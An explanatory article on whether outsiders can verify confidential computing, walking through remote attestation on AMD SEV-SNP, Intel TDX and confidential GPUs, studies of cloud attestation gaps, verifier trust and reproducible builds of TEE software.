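# Can outsiders verify confidential computing, or does hardware attestation only move trust to chip makers?

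## How a processor proves what software it is running

Confidential computing lets a machine process data that the machine's owner cannot read. The processor reserves a protected region for one program, blocks the rest of the machine from accessing it, and signs a statement identifying the program it loaded there. A remote user can check the statement before sending any data. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells access to its models through confidential computing, and in June 2026 Apple announced a version of Siri that relies partly on Google's confidential servers.

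The technique addresses a gap in ordinary encryption. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that encryption protects a database on disk and a request crossing the network, but a prompt sits unencrypted in memory while a model processes it. Whoever controls the server can copy it there. Customers have mostly had to rely on a promise that this won't happen. Many AI providers offer "zero data retention", meaning they promise to keep nothing a customer sends, but Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that users have no evidence that the software handling their requests follows the policy. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported signs of privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for customers, including on requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies, then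 removed 125 endpoints from its list of eligible ones.

Private messaging has the same gap. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp assume that a conversation is private to the people in it, but an AI feature that runs on a server needs the text. Confidential computing is the proposed solution. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) do not think it has resolved the conflict.

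Cryptographers have long wanted to replace "I promise not to look" with "I can't," as the cryptographer Matthew Green puts it in Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted, keeps the data secret without requiring trust in the machine's hardware. But *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a reference text from an industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, rates homomorphic encryption's speed as low. Protected hardware is far faster. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype chat service whose protection added just under 1% to response time, on a mid-sized model with long inputs. The practical approach therefore relies on hardware, and so on the company that makes it.

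Use is still patchy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to oversee AI models in operation, found that none of the four vendors it looked at, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, offered customers attested processing through its ordinary programming interface. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists two partnerships, Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, that are working to bring attested processing into production, and describes the gap between demonstrations and working systems as substantial.

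### What the hardware isolates

The protected region is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as an environment that provides some level of assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or alter the data in use inside it, or alter its code. Unauthorized parties include the host's operating system, its administrators, the service provider and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. The consortium's stated goal is more modest than marketing claims. It aims to make reading the data no longer an "economically or logically viable attack" for the machine's owner.

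TEEs differ mainly in how much software they enclose:

- **Intel SGX** isolates a single process, or part of one, in what Intel calls an enclave.
- **Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP** isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with an operating system of its own. The result is a confidential virtual machine.
- **Nvidia's confidential GPUs**, such as the H100, extend the protection to the chips that do most of the arithmetic in an AI model.

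Size matters because every line of code inside the TEE can leak the data. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, set out the trade: an enclave can hold very little software, but developers often have to rewrite their programs at considerable cost to fit it. A confidential virtual machine accepts an existing program almost as it stands, and often takes in a large and changing body of other software along with it. (Developers can also build a small virtual machine that resembles an enclave. The hardware does not force the bloat.)

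A confidential GPU cannot protect a prompt on its own, because the prompt passes through the server's main processor first. That processor therefore needs a TEE too, and the link between the two needs encryption. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), newer accelerators support an encrypted connection that ends inside the confidential virtual machine and keeps the host's operating system out of the path.

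### One attestation, step by step

Isolation is of little use to a remote user who cannot tell a TEE from an ordinary server imitating one. Remote attestation lets the user tell them apart. According to *Why is Attestation Required for Confidential Computing?* (Fernandez, 2023), the consortium that wrote the industry definition of confidential computing left attestation implicit until late 2022, when it amended the definition to require it.

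Suppose Ruth wants to ask a chatbot about a blood test. The chatbot company runs its program in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor that belongs to a cloud host. The mechanism described below comes from AMD's own walk-through, *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), but the short values are made up.

The work begins before Ruth connects. The host's hypervisor, the software that starts and manages virtual machines, hands over the initial contents of the chatbot's machine one page of memory at a time. A separate security processor inside the AMD chip keeps a running digest of those pages:

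digest(new) = hash( digest(old) ‖ page ‖ page metadata )

The sign ‖ means "joined to". A cryptographic hash turns input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that give the same string. Because each step takes in the result of the one before, a change to any page, or to the order of the pages, changes the final value. The host does the loading, but it cannot swap a page without leaving a trace. Let the final digest be 5c1e. (A real one on this hardware is 384 bits long.)

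Then the exchange runs as follows:

1. Ruth's app picks a random number, 48213, and sends it to the chatbot.
2. The software in the virtual machine has already made a key pair for encrypted connections. It hashes Ruth's number together with its public key, gets d70b, and asks the security processor for an attestation report containing that value. AMD reserves a 64-byte field for such data and does not interpret it. Contrast, a product of the German firm Edgeless Systems, fills the field in just this way, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*.
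3. The security processor writes the report. It puts in the digest 5c1e, the value d70b, the versions of its own firmware and the settings of the virtual machine, and signs the whole with a key that exists only on that chip.
4. Ruth's app receives the report, the chatbot's public key and a chain of certificates, and makes the checks in the table.
5. If every check succeeds, the app encrypts Ruth's question so that only the holder of the chatbot's private key can read it, and sends it. If one fails, it sends nothing.

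| What the app receives | What it compares this with | What a mismatch would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Signature by the chip's key, with AMD's certificates for that key | AMD's root certificate, already stored in the app | No chip certified by AMD signed this report |
| User data: d70b | The app's own hash of 48213 and the public key on offer | The report is an old one, or the key belongs to another machine |
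| Digest: 5c1e | The digest the app expects: 5c1e | The host started different software |
| Firmware versions and settings | The app's minimum versions; debugging switched off | The chip has a known flaw, or the virtual machine permits debugging |

The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report. Without it, the host could record a good report in March, replace the software, and present the same report in June. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which gives internet engineers a common vocabulary for attestation, explains that a signed report containing the number must have been signed after the number was generated.

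Including the public key in the report stops a dishonest host from running the genuine chatbot in one machine, fetching a valid report from it, and then answering Ruth from an ordinary server. Only the machine that the report describes can decrypt what Ruth encrypts with that key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement attested TLS, after the protocol that secures most web connections. Attested TLS ties the evidence to the encrypted session, so the user knows that the session ends inside the TEE.

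AMD also guards against outdated firmware. The chip computes its signing key from a secret unique to it and the version numbers of its firmware, so each set of versions has its own key and certificate. A chip running old firmware therefore signs with a key whose certificate ties it to those versions.

### The terms, on this example

The digest 5c1e in the report is the *measurement*, a hash of the software and configuration loaded into the TEE. The 5c1e stored in Ruth's app is the *reference value*, the measurement a checker expects if the right software is running. The two strings are identical but come from different places, and the check is only as trustworthy as the way the reference value got into the app.

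The app is the *verifier*, since it examines the report and decides whether to accept it. In other arrangements, a separate program or service does this. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for its encrypted service, describes a proxy program on the customer's side that appraises the report when the service runs on AMD hardware. When it runs on Intel TDX, Intel Trust Authority appraises the report, so the company that made the chip also judges the evidence from it.

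A *root of trust* is a component or key that the verifier has to assume is correct, because nothing more basic can verify it. Ruth's app assumes that AMD's root certificate is genuine, that AMD protects the matching private key, and that the security processor computes hashes correctly and keeps its own secret. No measurement covers these assumptions. Birkholz and colleagues say that the verifier relies on the manufacturer's endorsement for them.

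The *trusted computing base*, meaning everything that must work correctly for the privacy claim to hold, is wider. Powell counts AMD's hardware, the security processor's software, the main processor's microcode and all the software in the virtual machine. The hypervisor, the host's BIOS and device drivers, and the cloud management software are outside it. In AMD's model, the cloud host is trusted only to keep the machine running, which Powell compares to pushing the run button repeatedly.

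Real deployments differ mostly in what the measurement covers. Contrast's measurement covers the operating system's kernel, its initial files and its start-up settings. On Google's SEV-SNP machines, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, AMD's security processor measures only the virtual firmware that starts the machine. The records of the bootloader, the kernel and the programs above them go into a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip, which Google's hypervisor manages. The AMD signature therefore gives a customer who wants protection from Google much less assurance than the word "attested" suggests. With Intel TDX, Google stores all these records in Intel's module, in one register fixed at launch and others that later boot stages extend by the same hash-upon-hash rule.

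GPUs add evidence from a second manufacturer that must be checked. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journaling app from the company sol pbc that does all the checking on the user's own device. The app checks AMD's signature, a fresh statement from the virtual TPM about what the machine booted, and the GPU's evidence against Nvidia's root certificates, and it sends nothing if any check fails. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that starts the program serving the model only after the GPU's attestation passes its checks. If the code that enforces this rule is part of the measured software, the user can skip a separate GPU check, because a user who has verified the code knows that it would not have started the program with a GPU that failed.

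### What a valid report leaves open

If the chatbot company had added a few lines to its program that send a copy of every question to an advertiser, the security processor would still hash the program and sign the result. If the company had also supplied the reference value, Ruth's app would find a match and send the blood test. Attestation identifies software, but Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) stress in *They don't care about this* that it gives no assurance about whether the application's code deserves trust. The Trusted Computing Group adds that a hash is meaningful only once it leads to something real, such as an audit or published code. To link a hash to readable source code, an outsider usually needs a reproducible build, which gives everyone the same output bit for bit.

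The origin of the reference value deserves the same suspicion. Sol pbc compiles its values into the open-source app that users install. jer and extro argue that the company therefore cannot change what the app accepts without visibly shipping everyone a new release. This constrains the company only if somebody looks at the releases.

Honest software can also be compromised after it starts. Koirala, Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Vordr*, observe that present schemes for confidential virtual machines mainly guarantee the machine's state at boot. Ruth's random number shows that the signature is fresh, but the signed measurement may be weeks old, and it would not change if an intruder had exploited a bug since then. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect this to be the most common kind of failure, because the software inside TEEs is so varied and complex. Software that works as designed may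 still pass data on. An AI agent has to send out queries to look things up for its user, and Cryptography Engineering warns that a TEE does not stop those queries from revealing information.

The report also does not show that the hardware is sound. Its signature matches a certificate that the chip maker issued, so anyone who trusts the maker can trust the report, as Fernandez puts it. The report gives little assurance to anyone who does not trust the maker. A faulty or compromised chip can sign a report for software it never loaded, and a thief who copies a certified key in the factory can forge one. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that confidential computing generally does not aim to prevent tampering during chip manufacture or prolonged invasive attacks on the processor.

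Ruth still depends on AMD for the signing key and on the chatbot company for the meaning of 5c1e. The hopeful claim, made in Cohere's documentation, is that attestation turns "trust us" into "verify it yourself". In its strongest form, this claim means that an outsider can use public information to check the whole chain, from the program's source code to the chip that runs it. The sceptical claim is that where outsiders cannot make those checks, attestation only moves trust from the operator to the chip maker.

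## What outsiders would have to be able to check

Which of the two claims is right depends on who can do the checking. A service has *public auditability* if any outsider can carry out every step of its verification with public information and without permission. Outsiders include competitors, journalists, and researchers who have quarrelled with the company. Checking every step is the demanding requirement, because if even one component is secret, outsiders have to trust someone's claims about it.

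Most users lack the time and skill to read source code and rebuild it, so Wilde and colleagues expect a small group of experts to do this and publish the results for everyone else. Public auditability requires only that the company not choose the experts.

Companies often offer weaker measures that resemble verification by outsiders. Suppose Ruth's chatbot company publishes its program's source code and sells the service to a hospital, whose contract entitles it to attestation reports. An audit firm has inspected and certified the company, which also pays a reward to anyone who reports a security bug. Omar, a programmer with no contract, tries to check what happens to Ruth's blood test.

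Omar finds nothing wrong in the published code, but when he compiles it he gets 91fa instead of 5c1e, because the company builds with settings it has not published. He therefore can't tell whether the published code is what runs on the server. When he asks the service for a report, he gets an error, because reports are available only to contract customers. The hospital's checks don't help him, because they cover only the machines that answered the hospital. The audit certificate is public, but the audit itself is confidential and describes what the auditor saw in March. The bug bounty would pay Omar for finding a flaw, but it gives him no additional access. Even with open source code, customer verification, certification and a bug bounty, Omar has to take the company's word for what is running on the server.

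*On Attestation Dilution* (Castes, 2026) measures part of the standard by an attestation's "dilution", the number of hashes in it that the person checking cannot recompute from source code. On a typical machine with Arm's version of confidential virtual machines, the attestation has nine software hashes and a customer can usually recompute one, so the dilution is eight. The number depends on who is checking, and a cloud company that writes its own firmware may reach zero on the same machine where its customers cannot. Castes also warns against lowering the number by leaving hashes out, since software missing from the attestation can change without anyone noticing.

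### Nine checks and who can make them

The table breaks verification into steps and applies Omar's position to each.

| Step | Information it needs | Who holds it | Can an outsider do it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a fresh report | A report containing the outsider's own random number | The operator, which decides who may ask | On some services |
| Check the chip maker's certificates | Root certificate, the chip's certificate, revocation lists | The chip maker, which publishes them | Yes |
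| Learn whether the firmware is current or revoked | Version numbers, and a list of which versions are safe | The chip maker | Yes on Intel, by accepting Intel's list |
| Obtain reference values | The expected measurement of every layer of software | The operator, the cloud host, firmware vendors | For some layers, often only from the party under suspicion |
| Rebuild the software | Source code, exact tools and build settings | The developer and the cloud host | Rarely |
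| Read the source | Code for everything inside the TEE | The same companies | In part; firmware is often closed |
| Confirm that all users get the same software | A public record of releases, and an app that refuses anything else | The operator and whoever keeps the record | On a few services designed for it |
| Learn which machine answered and who holds it | The chip's identity and a record of its location | The cloud host | Generally no |
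| Examine the hardware design | Circuit designs, and a way to match a chip to them | The chip maker | No |

The certificate checks work well. The security firm CENSUS tried them on Intel processors in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). Intel's public service supplied the certificate chain, the security status of each firmware version and the revocation lists, and open-source software handled the rest of the checks.

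These checks still leave an outsider dependent on Intel in two ways. The status list includes only the flaws that Intel knows about and chooses to publish. CENSUS also notes that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each machine's attestation key. Intel could therefore alter a report, sign it again and leave the certificate chain intact. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but no outside check would reveal it.

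Reference values are much harder to get. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, no public database of good measurements exists for TPMs, the security chips that record what a computer loads as it starts. One reason is that the software can be combined in so many ways. A fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three sets of initial files has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations on one model of server, and 360 on five models. Another reason is that no one requires manufacturers to publish the values, and most don't.

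Large organisations mostly work around this with an event log, a list of the individual items that went into the hash. The verifier recomputes the hash from the list. If the result matches the signed value, the list of hashes is genuine, and the verifier can judge each item separately, such as whether the kernel is on the approved list or a setting is correct. A firmware update then changes one entry, and the verifier can still recognise the others. But the descriptions attached to the entries are not part of the hash, so an attacker can change them. Some manufacturers also record data in formats they have never documented. An outsider may therefore be able to confirm that the hashes are genuine but not identify what they represent.

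Unless an outsider can rebuild the software from its source code, even a correct reference value shows only that "some fixed software" is running (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026) concludes that for proprietary programs, the verifier has to trust the supplier of the reference values completely. Publishing source code is often not enough. Wilde and colleagues could rebuild only seven of 115 deployments from public documentation alone.

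A company could also publish trustworthy software but secretly run different software for one person. Preventing this requires a public record of releases and an app that checks the record before sending data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a working design. A user's device encrypts its data only if the key-management program that supplied the key appears in a public log and the rules on who may process the data are also logged. Anyone can trace the log entries to source code.

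The location of the machine matters because someone who can open the server can carry out attacks that a remote intruder can't. An attestation report rarely helps establish that location. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of AMD signing key. One is derived from secrets unique to the chip, as in Ruth's example. The other is derived from a secret that AMD keeps for each cloud company, so that virtual machines can move within that company's fleet. Amazon's machines use the second kind, which identifies the cloud company but not the chip. A chip's serial number doesn't show where the chip is either, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes to fill that gap with assurance about the data centre.

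The last row has no good answer at present. Some chip designs are open, but *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) finds no scalable way to confirm that a given chip matches a given design. Outsiders can check a program by rebuilding it from source and comparing the two copies bit for bit, but there is no equivalent check for silicon. Apple takes high-resolution images of components during manufacture and has a third party oversee hardware audits in its data centres. Such measures make tampering harder, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

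Experts with privileged access can check more. For *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), Google's security teams worked with Intel through the middle of 2025 to examine new TDX features and found vulnerabilities. Omar benefits from the fixes, but he could not have started the review.

### Trying the chain on rented machines

Many companies that use confidential computing rent their machines. When they do, Omar's chain includes the cloud host's software as well as the chatbot company's, although the host is meant to be outside the trusted computing base.

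Eisoldt and colleagues tested this on the three largest cloud hosts, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together had 63% of the market. Their taxonomy has three groups of questions:

- **Identity:** which hardware key signs the evidence, and can customers be sure that the report describes their own virtual machine and not a lookalike?
- **Evidence:** what does the system measure at launch and afterwards, what does the measuring, and can the customer reproduce the values?
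- **Trusted computing base:** which components can the customer verify, which must the customer simply trust, and can the customer replace any of them?

They examined five products, four on AMD SEV-SNP and one on Intel TDX. The table summarises the results most relevant to Omar, as of early 2025.

| Product | Fresh report direct from the hardware? | Host's starting software open? | How the operating system gets measured |
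|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure virtual machines (AMD) | No, only a copy saved at start-up | No | By a virtual TPM inside Microsoft's closed software |
| Microsoft Azure containers (AMD) | Yes | No | By AMD's security processor, but the operating system is closed |
| Amazon virtual machines (AMD) | Yes | Yes | Only by a virtual TPM that Amazon's hypervisor manages |
| Google virtual machines (AMD) | Yes | No | Only by a virtual TPM that Google provides |
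| Google virtual machines (Intel TDX) | Yes | No | By Google's closed firmware, into Intel's registers |

None of the five met the requirement that a customer should have to trust only the chip maker.

Microsoft's virtual machines fail at the first step of the chain. A layer of Microsoft software runs between the customer's operating system and the AMD processor. It requests one report when the machine starts and stores it, so the customer cannot insert a random number to tell a current report from an old one. The report contains a hash covering the virtual TPM's key, which lets the customer link the virtual TPM's later statements to AMD's signature. But the virtual TPM is part of the same closed layer, so AMD's signature covers a Microsoft program whose contents are unknown, and that program supplies the rest of the evidence. Microsoft was developing an open version of the layer, OpenHCL,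 but had not yet put it into these products.

Amazon did better with firmware, whose source is public. In *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg rebuilt the firmware and got the same value as in the attestation report. But a closed-source Amazon tool modifies the customer's disk image before launch, and the customer cannot retrieve the modified image. AMD's measurement also does not cover the operating system.

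That omission is serious enough to undo the protection. Scopelliti and colleagues describe an attack on a user who verifies the firmware and stops there:

1. The attacker starts a genuine confidential virtual machine with the expected firmware and a malicious operating system.
2. The malicious system asks the processor for a report and puts a hash of the attacker's own public key in the field for user data.
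3. The user checks the signature, the certificates and the firmware measurement, and all of them are correct.
4. The user encrypts the data with the attacker's key.

The attacker can then read the data on an ordinary computer. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that the user is practically no better off than without attestation.

One study grades cloud products by how far up the software stack customers can verify. Level 1 confirms that the hardware is genuine, level 2 adds the firmware, level 3 the kernel, and level 4 the operating system and applications. In tests on 26 March 2024, customers willing to trust the host could reach level 4 on all three clouds. Those unwilling to trust it could reach only level 2 on Amazon, level 1 on Google and level 0 on Microsoft. The tests predate the other study by about a year and cover only AMD machines, but the two studies agree on where customers have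 to start trusting each host again.

CENSUS looked more closely at Google, testing machines that combined Intel TDX with Nvidia H100 GPUs. It got access to them through a private preview programme, so Omar could not have repeated the work at the time. The testers verified much of the chain. They built their own Linux kernel image, calculated one of its expected measurements in advance, and found that value in the attestation report. They also rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX reports and got the same hash as Intel's official copy.

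Google did not release the source code of the firmware that starts the virtual machine. Intel's hardware measures this firmware, and a Google tool lets anyone confirm that the measurement matches a firmware file Google has signed. An outsider could therefore establish that the machine started with Google's firmware, but could not learn what it does without reverse-engineering the binary. The firmware also records the measurements of the software that loads after it, so a backdoor in the firmware could falsify those measurements.

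CENSUS had a similar problem with the TDX module, the Intel software that keeps confidential virtual machines separate from the host. It found no documentation or tools for rebuilding the module, so it had to treat the module's measurement as a black box. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, which is a few months older, states that the module has reproducible builds and cites Intel. The CENSUS account is better evidence of what an outsider could do in April 2025, because its testers had just rebuilt another part of the same system and had looked for a way to rebuild the module.

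The GPU's attestation report covers the firmware running on the GPU but not the driver on the main processor that loads it. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU. The customer therefore has to verify the driver through the processor's attestation, so every gap described above also affects verification of the GPU.

On these machines, the customer has to trust both the chip maker and the cloud host, so the claim that attestation only moves trust to the chip maker is, if anything, too generous. Eisoldt and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, this makes the products superfluous. That is too harsh for customers who mainly fear other tenants or an intruder in the hypervisor. As Scopelliti and colleagues point out, these customers can accept the host's firmware and still get strong isolation. But the verdict is fair where the host itself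 is the threat. For example, Germany's digital health rules, set by the body gematik, require technical measures that keep infrastructure providers from building profiles of users or accessing their keys, and a reference value supplied by the host does not meet that requirement.

The gaps have causes other than hardware. Eisoldt and colleagues suggest that governments can press cloud companies for access to data, that customers often lack the resources to maintain their own firmware, and that some customers worry about each other and regard the host as neutral. Amazon's open firmware shows that a host can close at least part of the gap. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) cites recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies that treat open-source firmware as a precondition for independent verification. Scopelliti and colleagues also raise the possibility that customers could start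 the virtual machine on their own hardware, verify all of it, and then move it to the cloud while it runs. AMD and Intel both support such moves, but none of the cloud hosts that Scopelliti and colleagues examined allowed them.

### Who runs the verifier

So far Omar has done the checking himself. Many customers instead send the report to a verification service, which returns a signed token showing whether the machine passed. Google Cloud describes two ways to do this. In the "passport" model, the machine gets its own token and presents it to whoever asks, so both sides must agree on the service beforehand. In the "background check" model, the machine hands over its raw evidence, and the party deciding whether to trust it picks the service. Only the second model suits Omar, because if a company publishes tokens but withholds the reports, he can check that a service approved the machine but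 not whether it should have.

A customer who uses the cloud host's own verification service is trusting the host again. Microsoft's service, for example, runs in an Intel SGX enclave, so a customer can request attestation of the verifier too. But the service's code is closed, and Eisoldt and colleagues found that customers could compare the enclave's measurement only with a value from Microsoft.

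Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, avoids this circularity. Unmitigated Risk (2026) recommends an independent verifier for this reason, and *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes the service as separate from cloud providers and able to check Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs together. But Intel runs the service, and Intel already certifies the chip's key and rates its firmware. Outside services also cannot inspect closed firmware, and Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that using such a service does not raise the level a cloud product can reach.

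An outside service can also make mistakes. CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service during its tests and reported it to Intel. It advises customers to check the token's signature and then compare the token with the original report, field by field. Doing this comparison properly already involves a good part of the verification, but a customer who skips it moves the root of trust from the processor to a web service. Google's review with Intel likewise says that customers may delegate verification but "must ultimately own that decision".

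Omar can avoid the problem by running the verifier on his own computer, but then he has to trust its code, which must handle a different report format for each type of hardware, plus the wrappers that cloud hosts add. Trustee, a widely supported open-source verifier, treats TDX and SEV-SNP on ordinary servers and on Azure as four separate platforms. Each needs code that reads complicated data from a possibly hostile sender, and a bug in the code for any one platform can compromise the whole verifier. Recipients of Trustee's verdict also cannot tell which version of that code produced it.

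*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy in which the evidence arrives with a reference to a small program that can check it. The verifier downloads the program, hashes it, and runs it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do. The signed result then includes the program's hash and, if available, the identity of the program's signer.

A dishonest machine could supply a program that approves everything, so whoever receives the result accepts only programs whose hash or signer it already trusts. The prototype handles AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX, and adds less than 3 milliseconds for AMD reports when the host machine speeds up the cryptography. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues still assume that an approved program applies the right checks and that nobody has compromised the verifier that runs it. TrustMee thus lets Omar see which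 rules a distant verifier applied, but he still has to trust its operator that it applied them honestly, unless he repeats the check himself.

### Openness by degrees

Full public auditability is out of reach while the last row of the table remains a "no". Companies can still be more or less open about the software, and *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* sorts the possibilities into three levels. Each builds on the one before and adds a new kind of reviewer:

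1. The company's own staff review the code. They sign a statement that endorses the finished program, identified by its hash, and publish the statement in a public log.
2. Outside reviewers get exclusive access to the source. They build the program themselves, confirm that the hash matches, and publish signed findings.
3. The company publishes the source, and anyone may review it and sign a finding.

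A company can apply different levels to different components, such as the third level to its own program and the second to a supplier's firmware. The scheme does not cover hardware and assumes that it works correctly.

Only the third level comes close to public auditability. At the first, Omar can confirm that the company has committed itself to a particular program and cannot later disown it, but he learns nothing about what the program does. At the second, he can check that a named reviewer signed a finding, but he has to decide whether to believe the reviewer. The framework defines transparency as letting reviewers examine a system and certify their assessments in a publicly verifiable way, so the public may be able to verify only the certificate. The framework's example of this danger is an audit of Amazon's Nitro system, another isolation technology. The audit's findings are public,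 but no technical mechanism links the design the auditors saw to the machines in service.

Ordinary users seem to value the difference once somebody explains it. The framework's researchers recruited 817 people online between August and November 2024 and analysed 758 responses. Participants watched a video about confidential computing and then rated how comfortable they would feel giving various kinds of personal data to imaginary assistant apps, each with one of the three levels of review or none. About half saw a short explanation, and the others saw one that ran about a minute longer and covered the technology's limits.

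Apps without any review scored lowest in both groups. People who saw the short explanation were most comfortable with the second level, review by hired experts. Among those who saw the longer one, comfort rose with the level of review, and three quarters preferred public source code to exclusive review. Some of the reluctance in the first group came from a misunderstanding, as 18% thought that reviewers could read or alter users' data, compared with 6% in the second group. For financial data, the pattern reversed in both groups.

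The study measured how participants felt about fictional apps, and participants were told to regard every reviewer as an expert. Real open-source projects aren't guaranteed expert review. Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two of the worst software flaws on record, were in public code that a large community was free to read. Publishing the source lets Omar read it, but someone competent still has to review it and confirm that the server is running that code.

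## Matching the measured program to its source code

Omar's check of Ruth's chatbot failed because the published code compiled to 91fa, while the server's report contained 5c1e. He can't tell why from the two strings, because nobody knows how to work back from a hash to the program behind it, and changing one character of the program gives a completely different string. Until someone compiles the source code and gets 5c1e, the measurement doesn't show him what the program does. *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, says that anyone who can't repeat a build must either trust someone who has confirmed that the program is safe or audit the finished binary. Auditing is slow, requires expertise, and has to be repeated for each new release.

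### What changes the hash

Compiling can add information to a program that isn't in its source code. Suppose the chatbot company compiled its program on Tuesday in /srv/chat, and Omar compiled the same code on Friday in /home/omar/chat. If the compiler records the date, or the location of each file for use in error messages, the two programs will have different hashes even though they behave identically. Wilde and colleagues list other causes, including the order in which a file system returns files, ownership details stored in archives, and random identifiers that some compilers generate.

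The same source code can produce different programs if developers don't pin its dependencies, the outside libraries and tools it needs, to exact versions. A build that uses the latest version of a library can give one result in March and another in June. The British bank Monzo had a similar problem with Amazon's tool for building enclaves. Monzo's *Securing our software supply-chain better with reproducible builds for enclaves* says that nothing stops the tool from downloading files during a build, so a change to one of those files could change the hash. A change in Docker, the packaging software that the tool relies on, also broke the bank's builds.

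Secrets make a build harder to reproduce. If a build inserts a private key or creates a new certificate, an outsider needs the secret to get the same result, but publishing it would defeat its purpose.

In *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, Meta engineer Lilly (2026) describes removing such differences from a Linux kernel. An ordinary kernel build records the time, the user and the machine, and signs add-on modules with a new key each time. Lilly built the kernel twice, hashed every intermediate file, compared the two lists and used each mismatch to find a cause. After many rounds of fixing and rebuilding, all roughly 4,800 files matched, and so did the finished kernels.

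Some of the fixes turned features off, including module signing. Lilly also worked on the standard public kernel, without Meta's changes for WhatsApp's servers. The experiment shows that the method works, but it doesn't yet let outsiders check the kernel that WhatsApp runs.

### Rebuilding 115 deployments

Wilde and colleagues set out to learn how often outsiders can complete this step. They started with a public list of 232 open-source applications for Intel SGX and 35 products from the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. A project stayed in the sample if it met three conditions:

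- It ran inside a TEE or supplied code for one.
- Customers could buy it without contacting the seller, if it came from a marketplace.
- It was active, meaning that its developers had changed it since January 2020, had not archived it by the end of 2025, and had not marked it as unsuitable for production.

This left 115 deployments, counting an application separately for each type of TEE it supports. To test one, the researchers needed its source code and either a reference value or a released program from which to calculate one. Only 27 deployments offered both. The most common failure, in 59 deployments, was to publish source code but nothing to compare it with. Another seven published a reference but no source code, and 22 published neither.

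The researchers compiled 25 of the 27; the other two needed libraries that were no longer available. Seven produced the right measurement using public documentation alone, including the service that Signal uses to find which of a person's contacts have the app. The researchers wrote to the developers of the remaining 20. Nine teams replied, and with their help the researchers reproduced three more deployments, bringing the total to ten out of 115.

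None of the 31 academic projects in the sample could be reproduced, and only one provided a reference value. The researchers left these projects out of the group comparison because academic projects are often prototypes. The table shows the other 84.

| Group | Deployments | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| **By build system** | | |
| Bazel, Nix or Yocto | 7 | 3 |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 |
| Docker build file | 11 | 2 |
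| None specified | 57 | 3 |
| **By hardware** | | |
| Intel SGX | 65 | 6 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 14 | 4 |
| Intel TDX | 3 | 0 |
| Not specified | 2 | 0 |

Bazel, Nix and Yocto make developers specify the exact inputs to a build. The differences between build systems were statistically significant (p = 0.012). If all the systems had the same true rate, differences this large would arise by chance about once in 80 times. But the top row contains only seven projects, and the tools may not explain all of the difference, because teams that already care about reproducibility are more likely to choose them. In the study's interviews, the one developer who treated reproducibility as a condition of release used Nix and Bazel.

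There are too few data to support Wilde and colleagues' conclusion that the problem doesn't depend on the TEE. The differences between types of hardware were not significant (p = 0.099), but the success rate for SEV-SNP was three times the rate for SGX. TDX had no successes in a sample of three, which would happen about two times in three even if its true rate were the 12% found for the whole group.

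The individual cases show how small the obstacles can be. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which other companies use to build shared ledgers, compiled without trouble in its SGX version and gave the wrong measurement. The missing detail was the name of the folder in which Microsoft's servers had built it. Once the developers supplied the name, the measurements matched. Microsoft has since moved CCF to SEV-SNP and documented the build, and the researchers reproduced the new version without help. (At the time of the study, an Azure product still used the old one.)

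Gramine lets ordinary programs run inside SGX. Following its Ubuntu 22.04 build instructions produced a program that didn't match the official release, which was made on Debian 11 with particular library versions, compiler flags and environment settings. The build matched once the developers had supplied all of these details.

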